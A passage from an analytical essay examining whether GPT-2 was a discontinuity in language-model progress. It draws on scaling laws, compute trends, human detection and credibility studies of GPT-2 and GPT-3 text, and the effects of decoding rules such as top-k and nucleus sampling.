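For example, training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Dividing $3.1 \times 10^8$ by 3,640 gives roughly 85,000, and raising that to the power 0.050 gives 1.76. The law therefore predicts an error of 1.76 per token, or a perplexity of about 5.8. (This is per token on web text, so it can't be compared with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.50 per word on Penn Treebank.) Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, along with some very small models, and found at most a slight departure from a power law, even after extending the trend by two orders of magnitude, so in this sense GPT-3 was on trend.

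Kaplan and colleagues also found that errors on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with errors on web text. GPT-2's error per word on the Penn Treebank also fell smoothly with model size, from 4.19 for the smallest model to 3.86, 3.70 and 3.58 for the larger ones. The last step roughly doubled the number of parameters and lowered the error by about 3.2%. GPT-3 is nearly seven doublings larger than the largest GPT-2. If the error had kept falling by 3.2% per doubling, GPT-3 would have reached a perplexity of 17.6, somewhat better than the 20.50 it achieved. This extrapolation ignores differences in training text and length of training, but it shows no sign of a jump with model size.

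Such laws summarise experiments and may not hold outside the range tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes, and includes a floor below which the error cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out of their formula but accepted that one must exist, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly. In early 2019, OpenAI had not yet published its own law, and Baidu's results covered recurrent networks and smaller amounts of text, so an outsider would have had to extrapolate a long way to anticipate GPT-2.

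### Training compute by generation

A scaling law doesn't include time, so whether scores improved steadily or jumped depends on how quickly laboratories raised their spending.

Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per parameter per training token. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about 800 million words of fiction, going through them 100 times. Counting this as 100 billion tokens gives about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2, but each step used 524,288 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues normally trained for 250,000 steps of the same size. If GPT-2 trained for as many steps, it used about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The other figures below come from Brown and colleagues.

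| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | about $7 \times 10^{19}$ (estimate) |
| BERT, larger version | Google | October 2018 | $5.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ (estimate) |
| RoBERTa, larger version | Facebook | July 2019 | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| T5, largest version | Google | October 2019 | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
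| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer, and T5 is a transformer that treats every task as turning one text into another. Both show how much laboratories were willing to spend on text models, though neither is a GPT-style language model.

Training compute rose about 17-fold in the eight months from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and about 260-fold in the 15 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since deep learning began. At that rate, it would have risen about 2.5-fold and 6-fold over the same two periods.

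Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a 260-fold increase in compute lowers the prediction error by 24%, while a 6-fold increase lowers it by only about 8%. Progress was therefore unusually fast over time, even though it followed a smooth curve in compute, because training compute grew so quickly. But looking only at OpenAI's models makes the rise in compute look more abrupt than it was. GPT-1 was a modest training run even for 2018, and by the estimate above, GPT-2 used only a little over twice as much compute as the larger BERT had four months earlier. Across the whole table, training compute climbed steeply in several steps at three companies, and GPT-3 was a much larger step than GPT-2.

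Ho and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a simplified chart of training compute, with a sharp rise around 2018 and 2019 followed by a return to the earlier rate of growth. On this account, 2019 was part of a temporary surge in investment. A forecaster who extended the Penn Treebank line from 2018 would have missed the surge unless they also had reason to expect bigger budgets.

### Scale or better algorithms?

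To separate the effect of better methods from that of spending, Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models on Penn Treebank and the two WikiText datasets, covering 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training text becomes more effective every year. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 14 months.

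Over the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, improvement at that rate would have had the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. Even at the fast end of the interval, the figure would be only about 10 times, while compute itself rose 260-fold.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between particular pairs of models. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2018 transformer language model and GPT-2, they attributed 49% of the improvement to more parameters, 46% to more data, and the remaining 5% to more efficient use of parameters and data. For GPT-3, scale accounted for about 93%.

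These percentages are less precise than they look. Ho and colleagues say that their model can't give reliable detail over short periods, and that larger budgets and better methods are hard to separate because they often arrived together. The model also can't separate better data from better use of data, which matters for GPT-2 because its developers chose its web pages with some care. When the researchers compared progress before and after various years, they found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017. Improvement was faster after that point, but they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

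They estimated that the transformer's contribution was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, or to nearly two years of ordinary improvement in methods, with an interval from 3 to 46 times. More recent work suggests that a single number is misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

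Gundlach and colleagues then removed the main refinements made to the transformer since 2017, one at a time and together. Combined, these refinements were worth less than 10 times as much compute, and they helped about equally at every scale. From this, the researchers estimate that better algorithms were worth about 3,360 times as much compute by 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 22,000 times. Most of the smaller total came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer was worth 352 times as much compute at 2023 compute budgets. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022, was worth 3.7 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms came more in jumps than a smooth exponential would suggest.

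Their result doesn't contradict that of Hestness and colleagues, who found the same slope for different designs but compared only recurrent networks. It also fits an earlier observation by Kaplan and colleagues that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

The main weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The largest network in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and small errors in the measured slopes become large when extended to 2023 budgets. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for the link between budgets and measured efficiency could cut the estimate of Ho and colleagues by about a factor of ten. They also cite Patel and Han, who argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining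 was coming mostly from data.

If the scale-dependent account is right, the change of design in 2017 and the later increase in spending can't be treated as separate causes. Transformers had a fairly small advantage in small training runs and a large one in large runs, so much of the benefit of the 2017 design would have appeared only when laboratories began to spend more, from late 2018 onwards. How much of GPT-2's improvement is attributed to scale, and how much to technique, then depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-1 was already a transformer, so comparing it with GPT-2 leaves out the change of design. Recurrent networks held the Penn Treebank records before GPT-2, so its lead over them includes the effect of switching to the transformer.

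## Did human readers find the text more convincing?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people have written. To find out how good a model's own writing is, researchers have to show it to readers, as several groups did between 2018 and 2021. Readers often found GPT-2's news stories credible, and untrained readers could hardly tell GPT-3's short articles from journalism. But none of these groups compared GPT-2 with the models that came just before it, so their results are much better evidence of how well GPT-2 wrote than of how much it improved on those models.

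### Detection, credibility and quality

In a detection test, readers see some texts by people and some by a machine, and say which is which. If the two are equally common, someone who only guesses will be right half the time. To interpret scores above 50%, it helps to suppose that readers recognise the source of a share $s$ of the texts and guess at the rest. Their accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 2a - 1$$

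An accuracy of 60% would mean that readers recognised only a fifth of the texts, and 75% would mean half.

These scores depend heavily on who is reading. Solaiman and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Daphne Ippolito and others in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, did no better than chance. University students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. Solaiman and colleagues also describe a study in which a tool that highlights statistical signs of machine text raised untrained readers' scores from 54% to 72%.

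According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, people are also better at spotting machine text in longer passages. A model's text can therefore pass as human because the readers were inexperienced, or because the passage ended before the text became incoherent.

In credibility tests, readers rate how believable a text is without having to consider whether a machine wrote it. This is closer to ordinary reading and more relevant to the fear of fake news. But readers can rate a story highly because of its subject rather than its writing. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, for example, a reader explained a rating with the words "Sounds like something Trump would let happen."

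Dull text can score well in a quality test, where readers rate how coherent or sensible a text is. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that is clearly more like a person. The program scored lower than DialoGPT only when raters also judged whether each reply was specific to the conversation.

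Averaging quality ratings is another problem, because one reader's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked 90 people to rate stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. They expected five results: that readers would prefer each model to the next smaller one, would prefer people to the smallest model, and would have no preference between people and the largest. Average ratings on a five-point scale produced only two of these results, and put the largest model significantly above the human writers. When the same readers instead estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another, all five appeared. The expected results were assumptions, but the experiment suggests that average ratings can miss real differences between models.

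Raters also tend to disagree with one another. Researchers usually report agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement in studies of machine text is often below 0.3. Such low agreement is a reason to distrust small differences in a quality test. It is harder to interpret in a detection test, because readers who can't tell the texts apart will guess, and their guesses will match only about as often as chance predicts.

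### What readers made of text before GPT-2

The best baseline comes from *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019), which first appeared in January 2019, a month before GPT-2. It compared ways of evaluating generated text, using online product reviews produced by 12 text generators published before 2018. Most were recurrent networks, and four used the methods of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell its output from real data. The researchers trained all but one of the 12 on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films.

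They then took 150 reviews from each generator, added 1,800 genuine ones, and recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person labelled 20 reviews, half of them genuine, and five people judged each review.

Individual readers were right 66.6% of the time, which by the formula above means they recognised about a third of the reviews. The majority vote of the five readers was right 72.6% of the time. Readers correctly identified 79% of the genuine reviews but only 54% of the machine-written ones. Agreement between readers was 0.27.

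So machines could already fool people before GPT-2, at least with short text in a narrow and rather formulaic genre. But the one generator not trained on reviews, a large general-purpose language model from Google, ranked towards the bottom with human readers. The generators that fooled people best also had the least varied output, and a reader who judges one review at a time can't notice that a program keeps writing nearly the same one.

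GPT-2's novelty was probably that one model could write passable text on many subjects, and at greater length, without special training for the genre. Short samples that could pass as human were probably not new. The product-review study did not test range of subjects or length.

### GPT-2's news stories

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch ran the main credibility experiments on GPT-2, using access that OpenAI gave them before the full release. In the first, GPT-2 continued a *New York Times* article from its opening one or two paragraphs. The researchers selected the most readable outputs from each of three model sizes and asked readers how credible they were. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was about 75%, statistically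 similar to that for real *New York Times* articles.

The selection makes this a test of GPT-2's best work. Solaiman and colleagues give two accounts of it. In one, the researchers kept three or four stories out of every 20, and in the other, they kept the best two or three out of 25. Either way, they discarded at least four-fifths of what the models wrote.

In October 2019, Kreps and McCain repeated the experiment without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Mechanical Turk read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain converted the sum of the three ratings to a scale from 1 to 10.

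| GPT-2 model | Average credibility (1 to 10) | Readers who gave the top score on all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 14 of 200 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 19 of 200 |

The smallest of the three models was significantly less credible than the other two, which were statistically indistinguishable. Each step up in size roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the credibility score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. The total gain was roughly 0.3 of a point on each four-point question. The scores show no sign of a sudden improvement at the top of the range. The experiment also left out the smallest GPT-2, which is the same size as GPT-1 and would have been the most useful for judging the change since 2018.

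Readers' comments suggest that the scores partly reflect their willingness to forgive errors. Many wrote that they couldn't follow the logic of the story. One pointed out that a story from the 355-million-parameter model had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some thought their story might be fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers often noticed inaccuracies but explained them away, and cared more about believability than accuracy.

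These scores are an imperfect measure of quality. The models wrote every story from the same sentence about one event. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another with different groups of readers, so differences between the groups could explain some of the differences in scores. They reported no score for a real article, so it's hard to tell how close 6.91 is to the score a journalist's article would get.

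Zellers and colleagues did include human writing when they tested Grover, a news model built on GPT-2's design. They compared four kinds of articles, with 100 of each: real news, Grover's versions of that news, articles from known propaganda websites, and Grover's versions of the propaganda. Three people rated each article on its style, whether its content made sense, and its overall trustworthiness.

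Grover's news scored lower than human news, but its propaganda scored higher than human propaganda, at 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness against 2.19. This doesn't mean that Grover wrote better than people in general, because the raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. Zellers and colleagues admit that this question emphasises style, and Grover had learned its style from thousands of news sites. Grover was also slightly worse than the human propagandists at keeping the article consistent with its headline, date and author (2.64 against 2.85).

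By mid-2019, models of GPT-2's size could write news that many casual readers accepted, though it was still worse than real journalism.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

To test GPT-3, Brown and colleagues asked people in the United States to read news articles of about 200 words and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. As a control, they included deliberately bad articles from a small model that was given no headline and chose its words more randomly. The last column of the table gives $s$, calculated from their results.

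| Source of machine articles | Readers' accuracy | 95% interval | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 86% | 83–90% | 72% |
| GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% | 52% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 22% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 36% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 24% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 24% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 20% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 10% |
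| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 4% |

Readers' accuracy fell as the models grew, and for the largest model it was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Readers spent more time on each article as the models got larger, so the decline wasn't due to growing carelessness. They did better against the model with 760 million parameters than against the one with 350 million, but this is probably because such tests are noisy.

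Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could more easily identify GPT-3's writing in longer articles. They took 12 Reuters stories, had the largest model write versions averaging 498 words, and recruited about 80 readers for GPT-3 and 80 for the control. Readers were again right 52% of the time for GPT-3, against 88% for the control. The sample of 12 stories is small, and 500 words is only about a page.

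Detection rates varied a lot between articles. Among the shorter ones, only 12% of readers correctly identified an account of a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written, while 61% identified a confused story about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's dinner jacket. Brown and colleagues listed factual errors, repetition and non sequiturs as signs of machine authorship, but thought they were often too subtle for readers to notice.

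Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, used the same detection test for the largest GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3, which makes theirs the most useful study for comparing generations of models. They collected 50 texts by people, 50 by GPT-2 and 50 by GPT-3 for each of three kinds of writing: stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news, and recipes. They cut each text off at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. They gave both models the same three human-written examples and used the same settings. On Mechanical Turk, 780 people judged five texts each, and no one saw text from both models.

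| Kind of text | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Readers could tell GPT-2's text from human writing slightly more often than chance, but did no better than chance with GPT-3's. The change was largest for stories, the most open-ended type of text. For recipes, where the title and ingredients leave little room for error, GPT-2's text was already almost indistinguishable from human writing.

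The fall in readers' accuracy from 57.9% to 49.9% was about as large as the test could show. Allowing for guesses, untrained readers recognised only about 16% of GPT-2's 100-word texts, and a model can't do much better than being indistinguishable from a human writer. If GPT-3's main improvement was in staying coherent over several pages, this test could not have detected it. The test may also have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage by giving it three complete examples to work from, which people didn't usually do.

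To find out why readers did so badly, Clark and colleagues examined a sample of 150 explanations from people who had read GPT-3's text. Comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Readers cited the same features as evidence for opposite conclusions. Many also underestimated what machines could write; one, for example, took a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son as a sign of a human author. Agreement among readers was close to zero, yet about half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

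The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of readers. Practice with three worked examples helped most, but raised accuracy against GPT-3 only to 55%. Readers improved mainly on stories, perhaps because the examples corrected the belief that machines can't be creative. Experts might do better than readers with a few minutes of training, but the advantage may not be large. *Language Model Behavior* cites a study in which graduate students in AI tried to find the point where a model of roughly GPT-2's size had taken over from a human writer. They were right 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

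### Does quality follow perplexity?

The long record of perplexity scores can substitute for the human tests that nobody ran if readers' ratings rise steadily as perplexity falls. Google's work on Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot it presented in January 2020, gives some support for this link between ratings and perplexity.

Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other settings. They measured each version's perplexity and asked raters whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of its percentage of sensible replies and its percentage of specific replies. In one set of tests, every version answered the same 1,477 conversation openings, and five raters judged each reply. In another, people chatted freely with the bot for at least 14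 turns.

Perplexity accounted for 93% to 94% of the variation in the ratings, and the relation was close to a straight line. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 per token and scored 72%. People scored 86% in conversation with each other, and Mitsuku, a chatbot that relied largely on hand-written rules, scored 56%. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity, but repeated tests of the best version gave nearly the same score.

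If the relation is a straight line, each one-point drop in perplexity brings the same gain in quality. A jump in quality equal to a given number of years of progress would then require a jump in perplexity equal to the same number of years, measured in perplexity itself rather than its logarithm. By that measure, GPT-2 was only about half a year ahead of the earlier trend on Penn Treebank. Taken literally, the Meena result therefore implies that GPT-2's jump in quality was small.

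There are good reasons not to take the link between perplexity and Meena's score too literally. All versions of Meena learned from the same collection of social media conversations, whereas GPT-2 differed from earlier record-holders mainly in its training text. Google also raised Meena's score from 72% to 79% by filtering its replies and adjusting how it chose words, so perplexity alone doesn't determine the quality of a model's output. And Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the linear relationship would continue at lower perplexities.

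The more basic problem is that Meena's raters judged one short reply at a time, while GPT-2 had impressed people with whole pages. Because mistakes add up over a page, quality could improve linearly for single replies and still jump for pages.

### The comparison nobody made

It is tempting to line up the detection results by date and look for a break.

| Study | Machine text | Readers | Accuracy |
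|---|---|---|---|
| Gârbacea and colleagues | Product reviews by 12 models from before 2018 | Untrained | 66.6% |
| Ippolito and others, as cited by Clark and colleagues | Open-ended text by GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Trained | 71.4% |
| Clark and colleagues | Stories, news and recipes by GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Untrained | 57.9% |
| Brown and colleagues | News by GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Untrained | 52% |
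| Clark and colleagues | Stories, news and recipes by GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Untrained | 49.9% |

GPT-2's text was easier to spot than the reviews written by older models according to one figure, and considerably harder according to the other. The two GPT-2 figures are 13.5 points apart, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 are only 8 points apart in Clark and colleagues' test. Much of the difference between the GPT-2 figures probably comes from the readers' training. Clark and colleagues warn that the other studies' figures are not directly comparable with theirs, because the set-ups, texts and participants all differed.

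None of these studies compared models from 2017, 2018 and 2019 in the same blind test, so the central claim, that text quality jumped with GPT-2, rests on indirect evidence.

The nearest substitute for a direct comparison of GPT-1 and GPT-2 is probably the GPT-3 series. Its smallest model is about the size of GPT-1, its 1.3-billion-parameter model is close to the size of the largest GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues trained both on the same mixture of text. Between those two sizes, readers' accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, and the share of articles they recognised fell from 52% to 24%. Such a large change from a tenfold increase in size suggests that readers would have noticed a clear difference between GPT-1 and GPT-2 even if OpenAI had not changed the training text.

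But nearly all of that fall came between 125 million and 350 million parameters, with little further improvement up to 1.3 billion. Kreps and McCain's scores also flattened towards the largest GPT-2. If both patterns are real, casual readers of short news stories would have noticed most of the change in a model much smaller than the full GPT-2. Neither result measures the rate of progress before 2018, which is needed to decide whether the change was a discontinuity.

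Someone could still run the missing test, because the parameters of GPT-1 and GPT-2 are public and Gârbacea and colleagues chose only generators with publicly available code. The main difficulty would be that readers have now had years of practice with machine text.

### Can people still tell?

In recent experiments, people mostly couldn't tell whether a news article was written by a journalist or a language model. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on articles by journalists and by six language models. Readers could not reliably distinguish the two, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters. With about two judgments per person, the study could have missed a small ability to tell them apart, but it would have detected a large one.

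Conversation is a harder test because the judge can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the three-party form of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 people online, and analysed 1,023 games. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

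Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, won 21% without a persona, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA writes far worse than GPT-4o, so how often a program passes for human in conversation is a poor guide to the quality of its text. The judges relied more on style and manner than on knowledge or reasoning.

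People may still be able to recognize machines in longer or more social settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports on group chats in which 17 people tried to work out which of the other participants were human. They could identify the AI agents with high confidence, although the agents were instructed to pass as people. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which may have been enough to give them away.

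## How much of the impression came from how samples were generated and chosen?

Readers see text that someone generated from a language model's probabilities using a particular decoding rule, and often only the samples that person liked best. Changing only the decoding rule could turn GPT-2's output from a readable news story into endless repetition or gibberish. Decoding and selection together probably explain much of the polish of OpenAI's showcase samples, but they can't explain GPT-2's perplexity scores, which are computed without generating any text.

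### Picking the next word

Suppose a model is continuing a story that so far ends with "At the top of the hill stood a". The second column below shows invented probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. The columns after it show each word's chance of coming next under four decoding rules.

| Next word | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
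|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 40% | 100% | 62% | 50% | 44% |
| church | 25% | 0 | 24% | 31% | 28% |
| tree | 15% | 0 | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| man | 10% | 0 | 4% | 0 | 11% |
| goat | 5% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| about 50,000 others together | 5% | 0 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest word. Temperature sampling picks at random, but first changes each probability $p_i$ to

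$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

where $t$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the likelier words. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest words and scales their probabilities up to 100%. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Top-k sampling keeps the same number of candidate words at every step. With a $k$ of 40, it includes dozens of wrong words after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and excludes hundreds of good ones after "She bought a". To address this, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps fewer words when the model is more confident.

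### Why the extremes fail

Always picking the most likely next word, known as greedy decoding, doesn't necessarily produce the best text, because the most likely sequence is rarely a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which will practically never happen. People also regularly use fairly unlikely words when they write, and greedy decoding leaves these out.

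Loops make this worse. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, the model gave the phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. Once a greedy program has written the same phrase a few times, it may never stop repeating it. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability, has the same problem.

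Holtzman and colleagues suspect that models' likeliest text is bland and repetitive because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models alone are unlikely to fix this. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an overview written after GPT-2's release, instead attributes the problem to how models learn, because a perfect model would have learned how rarely English text repeats itself. Both explanations are probably partly right. The coin example suggests that even a perfect model's likeliest text could be bland, but the self-reinforcing loops look like a flaw in the models.

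Sampling from the full list of words has the opposite problem. Each of the 50,000 least likely words in the table has almost no chance of being picked, but together they would make up about one in every 20 words, or around ten in a 200-word passage. Even if their combined probability were only 1%, 87% of such passages would contain at least one. Some of these words will fit, but the model's probability estimates for them are unreliable and, taken together, too high. After a word that doesn't fit, the model has to continue from text that makes less sense, which leads to more mistakes.

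Cutting off the unlikely words was a rule of thumb until Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason for it in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that removing words below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word could actually come next.

Holtzman and colleagues showed both failures on the prompt behind GPT-2's most famous sample, a report that scientists had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the second-largest GPT-2 model began a sentence about a study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With unrestricted sampling, it wrote about Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge" and a professor who had spoken to Sky News. Someone who had seen only these two outputs would probably not have thought that text generation had made a leap.

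### How much the rule matters

To measure these effects, Holtzman and colleagues had the same GPT-2 model continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each rule. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the generated text, which is low when the text is very predictable.

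The last column of the table below is a score called HUSE, which combines quality and variety. For each rule, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages was. A simple classifier then used those ratings and the model's probabilities to label text as human or machine-written. A higher score means the classifier made more mistakes.

| Decoding rule | Perplexity of the text | Passages stuck in a loop | HUSE |
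|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Raising $k$ from 40 to 640 increased the HUSE score from 0.19 to 0.94 with no change to the model. A $k$ of 40, which OpenAI used for the unicorn story, scores low because HUSE penalises text for being too predictable. A classifier can detect this from the probabilities, but a person reading a single page mostly can't, so giving up variety for fewer blunders was reasonable for a showcase. The HUSE scores for top-k and nucleus sampling also include an adjustment that mixes in some of the model's original probabilities, without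 which the scores would be near zero.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to judge only quality. They used the same size of GPT-2 with 20 combinations of decoding rule and setting to add 30 tokens to each of 48 prompts, each the first 20 words of a web text. Mechanical Turk workers saw five continuations of one prompt side by side and graded each from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The researchers turned these grades into more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons covering almost 10,000 samples.

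Raters scored unrestricted sampling lowest by a wide margin. Ratings generally rose as the settings became more restrictive and the text less varied. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between rules compared at the same level of variety, over a wide range of levels. Nucleus sampling clearly won only when the text was very restricted, followed by top-k and then temperature. Agreement between raters was low, at about 0.2, but two separate groups of workers produced the same ranking.

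In a smaller test with 100 sentences, ratings rose with the probability the model assigned to a sentence, up to a point, and then fell. The researchers call this decline the likelihood trap. Less than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were probable enough to be affected, so the trap mainly affects methods designed to find the most probable text, such as beam search.

These experiments hold the model fixed, so all the differences come from decoding. If one group tests a 2017 model with beam search and another tests GPT-2 with top-k sampling, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same settings for both models when they compared GPT-2 and GPT-3.

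### An older story model under the same rule

Most early attempts to generate open-ended text with neural networks used beam search, so some of the older models' reputation for dull, repetitive writing may be due to that decoding rule rather than the models themselves. OpenAI generated GPT-2's samples with top-k sampling, which *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) had already used nine months earlier for the Fusion Model, a 255-million-parameter network designed to write stories from a prompt.

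*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) compared the Fusion Model with the smallest GPT-2, which has less than half as many parameters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same stories as the Fusion Model, which Reddit users had written in response to prompts. Each model generated 1,000 stories of 150 words for each of many values of $k$, from 1 (greedy decoding) to the full vocabulary.

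| Measure | Fusion Model | Smallest GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word | 37.54 | 31.54 | – |
| Matches a human story to its true prompt, out of ten | 39.8% | 80.16% | 10% |
| Fails to prefer a story's original sentence order | 3.44% | 2.17% | 93.33% |

GPT-2's clearest advantage was in using the prompt, even though Fan and colleagues had designed the Fusion Model specifically to stay close to it. At the same $k$, GPT-2's stories also resembled the prompt more, named more people and places, and used more unusual words. The size of the lead is somewhat uncertain, because Fan and colleagues had originally reported only 16.3% for the Fusion Model on the prompt-matching test, probably with a different version of the code.

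The Fusion Model and GPT-2 were almost equally repetitive. With a $k$ of 10, 42.4% of the words in the Fusion Model's stories were distinct, compared with 60% in human stories, and GPT-2 did only slightly better despite having trained on 45 times as much text. Both models approached the human level when they sampled from the whole vocabulary, but their stories then lacked common sense and coherence from one sentence to the next. See and colleagues thought these were the problems worth working on.

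The study by See and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between GPT-2 and an earlier text generator, and it shows a real but uneven improvement. They suspected that GPT-2 used the prompt better because of the transformer's attention, which GPT-1 already had. If so, part of the gain dates from before GPT-2. However, the study had no human readers and tested only the smallest GPT-2, so it can't show how the full model's pages compared with earlier work.

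### OpenAI's showcase

The announcement in February 2019 contained eight samples, and OpenAI labelled each with the number of tries behind it.

| Subject of the prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Theft of nuclear material from a train | 1 |
| GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli fighting orcs | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns | 10 |
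| Acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| An attack on recycling | 25 |

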